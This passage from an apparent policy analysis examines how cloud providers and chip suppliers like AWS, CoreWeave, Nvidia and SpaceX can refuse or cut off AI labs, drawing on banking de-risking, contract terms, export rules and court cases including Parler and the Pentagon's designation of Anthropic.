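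GAO's survey gives the order some support, because about 68% of the border banks that had closed accounts cited the reputational risk of a customer type as a reason. But removing that reason would not reduce the cost of checking customers, so the bank in the example above would still lose £6,400 a year on the small account.

### How well the comparison fits cloud computing

| | Banks | Compute providers |
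| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of providers | Many ordinary banks, but five hold 92% of US trade-finance claims | A few large clouds and many smaller ones |
| Size of account | Often small | From a few dollars to billions |
| What the provider sees | The amount of each payment and where it goes | Chips and hours, but not the work itself |
| Consequences of a mistake | Fines of up to $8.9 billion, lost business | Penalties on the transaction, trouble buying more chips |
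| Options after a refusal | Another bank, perhaps with the same worries | Another cloud, perhaps with the same questions |

Account size is the most important difference. Even an expensive ownership check costs little compared with what a well-funded lab pays to rent thousands of chips. The closest parallel to the small bank account is a start-up or university group that rents a few dozen chips.

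To apply the formula to a foreign lab's cloud account, suppose the provider earns 15% on rentals at Nebius's rate of $4.50 per H100-hour, spends $6,000 tracing the lab's owners, and faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation. The penalty is the maximum in Commerce's January 2024 proposal, which is the greater of $250,000 and twice the value of the transaction.

| | 8 H100s for a week | 64 H100s for 30 days | 2,000 H100s for 90 days |
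| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rental | $6,048 | $207,360 | $19.4 million |
| Margin | $907 | $31,104 | $2.9 million |
| Ownership check | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Expected penalty | $250 | $415 | $38,880 |
| Left over | −$5,343 | $24,689 | $2.9 million |

The provider would refuse only the smallest customer, and would keep even that one if it could use the 20-minute check that the Commerce Department estimated would cost $39.

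The November 2026 rule changes the result because a data center may lose more from a delayed chip delivery than from a fine. If a seller holds back 10,000 H100s for 90 days because the data center cannot answer questions about one tenant, the data center loses about $14.6 million in margin. It should then refuse the lab with 64 chips if the chance that the lab causes such a delay is more than about 1 in 580. For the lab with 2,000 chips, the threshold is about 1 in 5. Small labs with complicated ownership are in the worst position, as small customers were in banking.

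In a chip shortage, a cloud provider that turns away a lab loses only the difference between what it would earn from the lab and what it would earn from the next customer in line. If both would pay the same price for the same chips, even a $39 check on the lab could lead the provider to choose the other customer.

Checks may also be less useful to a cloud provider than to a bank. A bank can become more confident about a customer over time by studying their payments. A cloud provider learns much less by watching a lab, so spending more on checks may do little to reduce the chance of a violation. The provider could respond by refusing anyone who looks unusual.

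Whether a refused lab can find another provider depends on why the first one refused it. If the lab has an undisclosed investor, a data center abroad that needs advanced chips from the same sellers will probably also ask who the investor is. GAO found that 80% of border banks had closed accounts because customers did not respond adequately to requests for information, and such a lab could be refused for the same reason. If the first provider lacked the staff to check a small customer, a competitor may accept the lab. Moving in the middle of a training run would still take time and money.

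### Remedies from banking

In November 2014, the Treasury bureau responsible for money-laundering rules said that banks should not drop money services businesses as a class. Based on its survey, GAO estimated that 58% of border banks closed such accounts for money-laundering reasons from 2014 through 2016. The statement did not end the closures, but without a comparison group, we cannot tell whether it reduced them.

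Treasury's 2023 strategy recommended rules requiring "reasonably designed and risk-based" programs, and supervision consistent with them (Nicodemus, 2023). It also recommended clearer guidance on money services businesses. A risk-based approach lets a bank spend less on checking safe customers, but the bank might not do so if a supervisor can later decide that it spent too little.

Regulators have been slow to examine their own part in the problem. In 2018 GAO recommended that they review whether fear of enforcement was making banks drop customers. According to the Charity & Security Network, the FDIC and Federal Reserve had still not done so by April 2020.

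Tiered checks set simpler requirements for accounts that can do little harm. India, for example, lets people open a small account with minimal documents if it stays below fixed limits on its balance and monthly withdrawals. The same approach suits cloud computing because the number of chips a customer rents limits the size of the model they can train. The Commerce Department could let providers use a quick identity check below a published amount of compute and reserve ownership checks for larger rentals. Some customers would split large projects to stay below the limit, as money launderers do with cash deposits.

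Banks can also share the work through a KYC utility, which collects a customer's documents once and makes them available to many banks. The Center for Global Development examined this and five other technologies, including biometrics and machine learning, and thought they might make checks cheap enough for banks to keep more correspondent accounts in poor countries. That is a forecast rather than a measured result. For a small lab, one verified ownership file would be much better than a new questionnaire from every cloud provider, if the lab could see the file and correct it. Otherwise, a single error could lead every provider to reject the lab.

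A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it follows specified steps. US law protects banks that report suspicious activity and, under certain conditions, banks that share information with each other about suspected money laundering. Since 2021 it has also protected banks that keep an account open at the written request of law enforcement. None of these provisions protects a bank just because it checked an ordinary customer properly and decided to keep the account. A safe harbor for cloud providers would need to offer that kind of protection, so that a provider that completed a published set of checks would face no penalty or delay in its chip deliveries if the customer had deceived it. The government would lose some power to punish careless providers, so the required checks would have to be good enough to catch more than the most obvious lies.

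## Cloud providers' and chip suppliers' own terms of use

A cloud company's contract usually gives it the right to turn away a lab, and Nvidia can attach conditions when it sells chips. These private terms apply even in countries where the government does not require checks on cloud customers. The main terms are usually in the acceptable-use policy, the part of a cloud provider's contract that lists what customers may not do with the service.

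### Standard terms for rented chips

A small lab that rents computing power from Amazon Web Services (AWS) normally accepts the terms by clicking a button. The acceptable-use policy (AWS, 2021) bans crime and fraud, violating other people's rights, promoting violence or other serious harm, child sexual exploitation, hacking, and spam. The Customer Agreement (AWS, 2026) sets out when the company can suspend or end the service. The Service Terms (AWS, 2026) add rules for particular products, including AWS's own AI services. The table compares these terms with the standard *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) of CoreWeave, a large specialist GPU cloud.

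| | AWS, rented machines | AWS, its own AI services | CoreWeave, rented machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of main terms | Use policy July 2021, agreement June 2026 | Service Terms May 2026 | September 2021 |
| Training a model | Use policy has no specific rule | No generating content in order to train a model, unless the service permits it | No specific rule |
| Building a competing model | Use policy has no specific rule | No generating content in order to develop a "substantially similar" model | No specific rule |
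| Dangerous uses | Six general bans | The same bans, plus AWS's Responsible AI Policy | General bans, including harm to CoreWeave's reputation |
| Monitoring | AWS may investigate and request information | Also automated abuse detection on Bedrock, its model platform | CoreWeave may investigate but need not |
| Suspension | Immediately on notice, on listed grounds | The same | At CoreWeave's "good faith discretion" |
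| Changes to the terms | On posting | On posting | On posting |

Other providers have similar general bans. Google (2025) prohibits using Google Cloud to promote violence or for illegal, infringing, or fraudulent purposes, and the October 2025 version of its policy expressly covers resellers. Fluidstack, another specialist GPU cloud, bans use for any unlawful purpose (*Acceptable Use*, 2025).

None of the clauses described here requires developers who train models to test them for safety, stay under a compute limit or report to the provider. AWS's acceptable-use policy would probably allow a lab to use AWS machines to train a model that finds software flaws, as long as nobody used the machines to attack anyone.

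AWS and CoreWeave both restrict one type of computation, cryptocurrency mining. AWS bans it, and CoreWeave allows it only with written permission. Evidently, neither company objects in principle to limiting what customers may run.

The closest thing to a safety condition is in the terms of Sinnet, the Chinese company that operates AWS's Beijing region. They require customers who offer generative AI services in China to complete any legally required security assessments and government filings. The clause covers offering a service rather than training a model, and only repeats a duty customers already have.

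### How much discretion the provider has

AWS can suspend a customer if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could harm other customers, could be fraudulent, or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. The last ground is so broad that AWS might be able to suspend a lab whose model attracts lawsuits, even if the lab hasn't broken any law.

CoreWeave bans customers from harming its reputation, a standard similar to the one that President Trump's 2025 order told bank regulators to stop using. It also prohibits conduct likely to provoke retaliation against it, such as an attack that floods its servers with traffic, so a lab could break the policy by angering people who are likely to attack CoreWeave in response. CoreWeave can suspend or terminate service even for unintentional violations.

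Copyright complaints are a more ordinary risk. If a publisher complains that a lab's training data includes pirated books, and AWS reasonably believes the complaint, it can ask the lab to remove the material. If the lab has not done so within two business days, AWS can disable access to the data, or suspend the service if it cannot disable access. The lab would have very little time to check a dataset of several trillion words.

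AWS can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. A lab that received this notice on the first day of a 90-day training run would complete only a third of it. AWS can terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". Because a request need not be a legal order, an official could in principle get a lab cut off just by asking. In banking, the FDIC's list of risky merchants discouraged some banks from serving those merchants without ordering them to stop.

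After an ordinary termination, AWS leaves the customer's data in place for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it if they have no unpaid bills. AWS doesn't promise this when it terminates for cause or at a government's request, so a lab that stores its only copy of its model weights there could lose them.

Neither AWS nor CoreWeave commits in its acceptable-use policy to publishing how often it enforces the policy, so the policies do not show whether either company has ever stopped a training run. Model developers were not very open about enforcement either, at least in 2023. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten leading developers it reviewed disclosed what users could and could not do with their models. Only three disclosed how they enforced those rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

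### Training on the output of a provider's models

AWS's list of "AI Services" includes Bedrock and Amazon's Nova models but not EC2, the service through which customers rent machines. The restrictions on training apply only to the listed services, so a lab can use EC2 to train a model that competes with Nova.

A lab might rent 500 H100s on EC2 and use Amazon's Nova to write practice problems for its new model. AWS allows the lab to train on the rented chips, but not to generate the problems for that purpose unless Nova's own terms permit it. If this counts as a material breach, AWS can suspend "any portion or all of the Services", including access to the chips.

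The clause applies only when the customer generates content for the "express purpose" of training. A lab that used Nova to answer customers' questions and decided a year later to train on the answers could argue that it had no such purpose when it generated them.

AWS's clearest restriction on training protects the AI services it sells, and it applies regardless of how dangerous the new model would be. AWS has a legitimate interest in stopping customers from copying its products cheaply. But a clause meant to prevent dangerous training would also cover labs that generate their training data elsewhere.

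### What OpenAI got in its contract with CoreWeave

Large customers can negotiate much better terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which CoreWeave filed with the US securities regulator, forbids CoreWeave to suspend the service except in a few cases:

- a law-enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires it;
- a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave;
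- a planned outage that both companies have agreed to;
- an event outside CoreWeave's control, as the contract defines it;
- circumstances set out in a separate clause that deals with payment, or a request from OpenAI itself under the security standards.

CoreWeave must tell OpenAI immediately about the cause of a suspension, share what it knows, and keep the interruption as short as possible. If the cause is a law-enforcement order, CoreWeave must cooperate with reasonable requests for help in OpenAI's challenge to the order. OpenAI generally does not pay for service it does not receive, whereas AWS's standard customers remain responsible for fees they incur during a suspension.

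The contract also bars CoreWeave from looking at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it, and even then CoreWeave must first give written notice. CoreWeave may collect statistics such as uptime, errors and capacity use, but not in enough detail to reveal OpenAI's data.

An acceptable-use policy still applies, but it is attached to the contract, so CoreWeave presumably can't change it by posting a new version on its website. The contract lists several documents whose material violation counts as a material breach, and the policy is not among them. But violating the policy can remove the usual limit on what OpenAI must pay to cover third parties' claims against CoreWeave. In this contract, the policy seems to matter most as protection against lawsuits.

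CoreWeave's contract with Meta also has its own acceptable-use policy attached. A start-up that signs up online cannot negotiate its terms like this. A customer's protection therefore depends largely on how much it spends, even though the biggest customers can train the most powerful models. A lab the size of Reflection can probably negotiate, but it is less clear whether a lab like the one in Montreal, spending $19 million over 90 days, could.

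### SpaceX's right to take back computing power

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic. Elon Musk claimed on X that SpaceX had the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's models did things that harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the press release did not mention this condition, and it is unclear whether the contract contains it.

If the contract does contain it, its effect depends largely on who decides what harms humanity. Only three months before the deal, Musk had called Anthropic "evil", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). A tenant would want the contract to define harm, require evidence of it and have a neutral person judge it.

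SpaceX might never need the condition, because it can end the deal more easily by giving notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, but that either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Musk later described a base term of 180 days followed by the 90-day notice period.

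SpaceX also builds the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude. The Next Web points out that the agreement's short term lets SpaceX reclaim the chips if it needs more to train Grok. It could do this for purely commercial reasons without accusing Anthropic of anything, though a public condition about harm would make the decision look principled.

Anthropic can use the 90 days to move its work to other clouds. Reflection, which also rents from SpaceX, would find that harder during a shortage of computing power, although it has a second large supplier, Nebius.

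### Nvidia's limit on Chinese business

Nvidia has power over cloud companies because it controls a scarce product. In the first half of November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. The condition was introduced during the summer and applies worldwide, but only to future contracts, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Sales staff and regional teams passed it on verbally, and apparently no official document sets it out, according to *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* in Tom's Hardware.

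Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when the news agency AFP asked about it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. It said US policy encourages cloud providers to build on American infrastructure and "win business everywhere they can", which is hard to reconcile with a limit on Chinese customers.

Press accounts differ on what Nvidia measures. TechRadar describes a share of revenue, and Yeni Şafak a share of services sold. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* cites a CNBC report of a limit on the share of chips. Suppose a cloud rents 450 chips to Chinese companies at $6 an hour and 550 to others at $4. Chinese companies have 45% of the chips but pay 55% of the revenue. The cloud would meet one version of the condition and fail another, and no published text shows which version is correct.

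After Commerce released its rule on remote access on November 16, companies that sell Nvidia's chips went further and told neoclouds to exclude Chinese firms altogether if they wanted to keep buying, Singh reports, again citing CNBC. The warning applies even to neoclouds that rent only a small part of their capacity to Chinese companies. Some sellers also seemed to be looking for other buyers for chips meant for data centers with Chinese tenants.

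This is the clearest sign so far of de-risking in the supply of computing power. The rule's new threshold allows about 757 H100s per data center, but the sellers' reported limit is zero, so even a Chinese start-up that wants 50 could lose access. The evidence is still thin because it comes from unnamed people in the industry and describes a warning, not a refusal of a named start-up.

### Checks on where the chips are

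On November 30, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which helps verify where chips are. Nvidia had introduced the software in 2025 as an opt-in tool for managing data centers. It now covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The software uses data from the servers and the time that signals take to travel, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. The basic calculation for this kind of check is

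maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers per second. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometers away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore. A slow response proves much less, because an overloaded network can also cause one.

Nvidia will use the system to verify chips during Commerce's inspections and will also inspect sites itself after delivery. It has not disclosed any penalties or procedures for a cloud company that fails to comply.

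These checks could help against smuggling, which is very profitable. TechRadar reports that B300 hardware sold for about $2.8 million in China in October, compared with about $600,000 internationally. The checks do little about remote access, because a chip in Johor is still where it should be when a Shenzhen lab rents it over the internet.

The burden falls mainly on the cloud company, but its tenants may have a privacy concern. The opt-in version also recorded power use and temperature, which can reveal something about the work running on the chips. If the required version sends Nvidia the same readings, Nvidia could learn when a lab is training and on roughly what scale. Nvidia invests in AI developers, including Reflection and Thinking Machines, so those developers' competitors might reasonably want to know who at Nvidia can see this information.

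### What prompted the conditions

TechRadar links the limit on Chinese business to growing pressure from Washington over how advanced chips reach Chinese companies. The limit dates from the summer, so it was not a response to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed, which broke on October 29. During 2026, Nvidia had also more than halved the number of Asian companies it allows to buy its AI chips.

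Politics probably played a larger part in the location checks. On November 23, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its export blacklist, Lau and colleagues report. Democrats had just won control of both houses of Congress and promised to investigate Nvidia. Nvidia announced the checks as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, prepared to testify, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

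Nvidia's position on new legislation is less clear. CNBC reported in late November that Nvidia had warned customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose cloud providers and their customers to legal action. A few days later, Nvidia said it supported legislation to formally authorize the new restrictions. It may have had a different bill in mind, or changed its position before the hearings.

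### How the private conditions differ from the law

| | November 2026 rule | Nvidia's reported limit | Chip sellers' reported warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose business counts | Companies from Macau and 22 other countries | Chinese companies | Chinese companies |
| Limit | 12 million TPP per data center or group of linked ones | About half of a cloud's business | None allowed |
| Where it applies | Outside the United States | Worldwide | Neoclouds that buy from these sellers |
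| Existing customers | 90 days to get a license | Exempt under current contracts | Not reported |
| Form | Published regulation | Verbal | Private warning |
| Way to get permission | License from Commerce | None reported | None reported |

If Nvidia counts chips, its limit is stricter for small clouds than the rule's threshold, and looser for large ones. A cloud with 1,000 H100s could rent 600 to several Chinese start-ups and stay below the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, but it would break Nvidia's condition. A cloud with 20,000 H100s could rent 8,000 to Chinese companies and meet Nvidia's condition while exceeding the legal threshold more than tenfold. For a cloud with one data center, the two limits are equal at about 1,500 H100s.

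A small cloud provider also has fewer customers to help cover its costs. A Singapore provider told the Financial Times that finding enough international customers had become difficult and that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business". If such providers close or stop expanding, local labs with no Chinese connection lose a supplier too.

Nobody has shown that Nvidia's limit works. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* called its effectiveness unclear. Since the limit covers only future contracts, a Chinese tenant with a long lease might not be affected for years.

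### The case for leaving it to contracts

Private terms can take effect faster than regulation. Nvidia's limit was in place months before Commerce released its rule, and AWS can change its terms by posting them online. Commerce has still not finalized its 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers. Contracts can also apply in countries where the US government has little authority, and a provider can tailor them to one customer's work, as CoreWeave did for OpenAI.

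Cloud companies can change their terms of use quickly, but they have hardly used this ability to make training safer. AWS and CoreWeave last updated their acceptable-use policies in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, though either could have added a testing requirement since then.

Cloud providers and chip suppliers have some good reasons not to require tests in their terms of use. A provider usually cannot see what a customer is training, so it could not easily check whether the customer had done the tests. If only one provider required them, it would also lose business to competitors. Nvidia faces less competitive pressure, so it can impose conditions that a single cloud company could not. But it is further from the training run and often relies on the cloud company to know who the customer is.

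Cloud providers and chip suppliers set terms mostly to limit their own exposure to lawsuits, bad publicity and trouble with the US government. This can benefit the public, since a company that fears liability has reason to stop a customer from hacking. Companies have less reason to act against a dangerous model that has not hurt anyone yet, because nobody can sue over it.

The discretion these contracts give providers is more worrying when a provider competes with its customers. Google and SpaceX rent chips to labs whose models compete with their own. Amazon sells its own models and has invested in Anthropic, whose Claude models AWS also resells. Under the terms for Claude, AWS and Anthropic may share information about a customer's account and usage, so a lab that buys Claude through AWS may be revealing that information to a rival.

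AWS promises not to use a customer's content, or usage data that identifies the customer's account, to compete with that customer's products. This gives a small lab some protection against copying, though the lab would have trouble detecting a breach. AWS can still end the agreement with 30 days' notice and no explanation, cutting off the lab's access to the chips.

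## When a provider cuts off a customer: reasons, appeals and courts

A lab that loses access to its chips under terms like Amazon's would have to either persuade the provider to reverse its decision or go to court. No developer is known to have fought such a case over a training run, so the closest evidence comes from other customers. Two of those cut-offs are well documented. Amazon Web Services suspended the social network Parler in January 2021, and Microsoft disabled services to an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025.

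### Amazon and Parler

Parler, which removed as few posts as it could, had run on AWS since 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts. On January 9, 2021, three days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, AWS told Parler by email that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. the next day. Parler went offline that night and sued on the morning of January 11.

AWS relied on its acceptable-use policy, which at the time banned "illegal, harmful, or offensive" content, and gave the court examples of violent posts. According to the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021), Parler did not deny that posts like these broke the policy, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. AWS said it had raised the problem repeatedly in the weeks before the suspension, while Parler said it first heard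 of a material breach only hours before.

Parler asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would make AWS restore the service while the lawsuit continued. To get one, a company normally has to show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer harm that money cannot repair, that it has more to lose than the other side, and that the order would serve the public. The judge refused Parler's request on January 21.

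The contract gave Parler 30 days to fix a breach, but the next clause let AWS terminate immediately whenever it could suspend a customer, and it could suspend any customer in breach. Parler also alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter, Parler's competitor. Parler had no evidence of any agreement, and AWS did not host Twitter's feed.

The ruling left the rest of the lawsuit open. Parler came back online in February with another host, then dropped the federal case and sued in a state court. Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler* had pointed out that coming back online would make the request for an injunction moot, so Parler could not appeal the refusal. An AI lab that quickly found chips elsewhere would also be unable to appeal a refused injunction.

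Ten days is fast for a court decision but a long time to interrupt a training run. At Nebius's rate, a lab with 2,000 H100s uses $216,000 of computing power a day, so a ten-day wait for a similar decision would cost it about $2.2 million of computing power, or a ninth of a 90-day run.

The lab might have a better case than Parler on the facts, because a provider usually cannot see what a lab is training, whereas anyone could read the posts on Parler's app. But under AWS's current terms, the lab might have to show that AWS was unreasonable to see a security risk, which is harder than showing that its model is safe. The judge in Parler's case also gave a lot of weight to public safety. A provider could make the same argument about a half-trained model, and the court would have much less evidence for testing it.

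### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would conduct a formal review with help from technical consultants. Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

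Microsoft had not found this use itself. In May it had reported that an earlier review found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. In the second review, it examined its own business records, not the content its customer had stored. The records supported parts of the news reports, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, according to WN Hub's *Microsoft has "ceased and disabled" certain services to Israel's Ministry of Defence* (2025).

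In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on September 25 that the company had disabled "a set of services" to the Israeli defence unit. A senior executive had informed the ministry late the previous week, according to a Guardian article reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The cut-off did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity services to Israel (Khaleej Times, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians*, 2025).

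The ministry is not known to have appealed or sued. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to AWS, so the ministry may not have needed to.

Microsoft took seven weeks to act after the news reports, while AWS gave Parler a day and a half from its final email. Part of the difference is that AWS feared more violence within days, but a defense ministry also has more bargaining power than a small social network. Neither provider had to follow a fixed procedure.

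Microsoft's narrow cut-off is the most useful precedent for an AI developer. A provider that suspects a lab of forbidden training could stop that job but leave the lab's storage running, so the lab keeps its weights and other work. The case also suggests that accusations may come from leaks or journalists, so a lab could face a review based on claims by people it cannot identify. Billing records alone might not show whether those claims are true.

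### Contract claims and caps on damages

A developer's most obvious claim is that the provider broke the contract. But standard terms contain few promises to keep the service running, and they limit what the developer can recover. Cloud contracts commonly cap damages at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. They exclude lost profits, and many also exclude the cost of a replacement service.

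Suppose a provider wrongly cuts off the Montreal lab on day 10 of its 90-day rental of 2,000 H100s. The lab has paid about $2.2 million. If it rents the same chips for the remaining 80 days at Amazon's on-demand price of $6.88 an hour instead of $4.50, it pays an extra

2,000 chips × 24 hours × 80 days × $2.38 = $9.1 million

A 12-month cap would cover less than a quarter of this cost if the lab had bought nothing earlier, and a clause excluding replacement costs could prevent the lab from recovering any of it. The lab has the least protection at the start of a run. By day 80 it would have paid $17 million and have only ten days of computing left to replace, so the cap would hardly matter.

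The cap can also leave a lab with neither an injunction nor full compensation. Parler admitted that damages could compensate for much of its harm, and the judge counted this against its request for an injunction. A lab could likewise be denied an injunction because damages would be enough, and then be unable to recover more than the cap allows. Its case for an injunction would be stronger if it could show that the cut-off would put it out of business, which courts in the western United States accept as irreparable harm. Courts in some states also refuse to apply a cap to deliberate wrongdoing.

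### Competition law

Competition law might help a lab whose provider also builds AI models. If Google cut off a lab that competed with Gemini, the lab could argue that Google was protecting its own model.

An antitrust claim against the provider would face two obstacles in the United States. The part of the Sherman Act that Parler used against Amazon Web Services (AWS) requires an agreement between companies, and a provider can cut off a customer on its own. Another part covers companies that act alone, but only if they have monopoly power or a dangerous probability of getting it, and even a monopolist can usually choose its customers. Parler put AWS's share of the global cloud market at a third, and courts rarely find monopoly power when a company's share is below half.

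EU law can require a dominant company to supply a competitor, but generally only if the competitor cannot manage without the service. That is hard to prove when dozens of cloud providers rent out H100s. A lab would have a better argument during a chip shortage, or if it needed a very large cluster that only two or three companies could provide.

### Which European rules cover cloud hosting

Two EU laws give customers some procedural protection. The Digital Services Act regulates companies that store or transmit other people's information, and the Data Act makes it easier to change cloud providers. The table describes both laws as they were adopted.

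| Rule | Does it cover cloud hosting? | What it gives a developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Services Act: reasons for a restriction | Yes, if the provider objects to information the customer supplied | The facts, the legal or contractual ground, and ways to seek redress, no later than the start of the restriction |
| Digital Services Act: internal complaints and out-of-court settlement | No, only online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces | Nothing |
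| Digital Services Act: yearly reports on content moderation | Yes, except for small providers | Totals, not an explanation of its own case |
| Data Act: switching | Yes, including rented machines | Normally a 30-day transition to a new provider, and at least 30 more days to retrieve data |

The duty to give reasons would clearly cover a European equivalent of Parler, but it is less certain to cover a training run. A lab's datasets and code are information it has supplied, so a provider that suspends the lab over pirated books would owe it an explanation. The duty may not apply if the provider objects to the amount of computing or to an investor in Beijing, because neither is information the lab has stored. The duty also does not help a lab if the provider rejects its application for an account.

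The Data Act covers customers that choose to leave. It does not stop a provider from ending the service or require it to explain why. It is also unclear whether a customer would still have the 30 days to retrieve its data if the provider ended the service. The law's main value to a small lab is practical, because the lab can keep a second provider ready if moving is cheap.

### When an official is behind the cut-off

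The US Constitution restricts the government, so it rarely helps a customer against a cloud company. Parler did not claim that AWS had violated its right to free speech, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington said such rights exist "only against a governmental entity". The Constitution can help if an official used the provider to punish the customer.

The leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided in May 2024. Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that supervises insurers and banks. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she urged those companies to reconsider their ties to gun groups. The NRA alleged that she also told the insurance market Lloyd's in a private meeting that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring such groups.

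All nine justices held that the alleged conduct, if true, would violate the First Amendment. An official may criticize a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but may not threaten those companies in order to suppress the group's speech. Courts look at the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

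In 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that Vullo was nevertheless immune from damages, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. A developer in the NRA's position might therefore stop the pressure but receive no damages.

A small lab would struggle to use *Vullo*. It would need to know about a private conversation between an official and its provider, and to show that the provider cut it off because of that conversation and that the official was targeting its speech. *Vullo* offers little help if the official was worried about a Chinese shareholder or a model that finds software flaws. Operation Choke Point drew similar complaints from merchants who had lost their bank accounts and could not easily prove why.

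Labs that lose chips because of the November 2026 rule will also find it hard to challenge Commerce in court, because US export law exempts its decisions from the usual review of whether an agency acted reasonably. A lab could still bring a constitutional claim, and might be able to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

### The Defense Department's order against Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was already using Anthropic's Claude and wanted the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

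On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted on X that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Read literally, the order threatened Anthropic's supply of computing power. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, noted that Anthropic depends on large clouds such as AWS to train and host its models, and called the order "the equivalent of the death penalty for Claude" (Defense One, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in Anthropic and also supplied the military, and that the legal basis for the ban was unclear. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon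 Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* reported that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the ban would effectively stop Anthropic from working with partners such as Amazon.

No cloud provider is known to have cut Anthropic off. The harm the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described came from the company's customers. More than a hundred asked about the order, many defense contractors looked for ways to stop relying on Claude, and one partner switched to a competing model for a government contract. In May, after the court blocked the order, Anthropic signed its deal with SpaceX, itself a major military contractor.

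Hegseth had invoked two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on March 9.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| What Anthropic challenged | The public orders, and a designation under a defense procurement law | A designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| First ruling | March 26: order blocked | April 8: designation stays in force for now |
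| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |
| Free speech | Officials punished Anthropic for public criticism | Officials reacted to failed negotiations, not to speech |
| No hearing beforehand | Unlawful, because nothing showed it was urgent | Excused, because of wartime urgency |

The California court dealt most directly with the threat to Anthropic's suppliers. It called the ban on contractors dealing with the company a "secondary boycott" and held that the ban went beyond the Defense Secretary's powers. The law he cited lets him keep a company out of sensitive military systems, but it doesn't let him make every defense contractor stop dealing with that company. According to live notes published by Lawfare, the government was no longer defending the ban by the final hearing, where its lawyer said the across-the-board version was no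 longer in the case.

The court cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's claim that a contract dispute involved no protected speech. It also relied heavily on what officials had written in public. Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "arrogance", and according to the department's memorandum, the risk grew as the company became more hostile in the press. The memorandum was dated March 2. On March 4, its author emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

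The D.C. Circuit reached a different result under a differently worded law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" by a contractor, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

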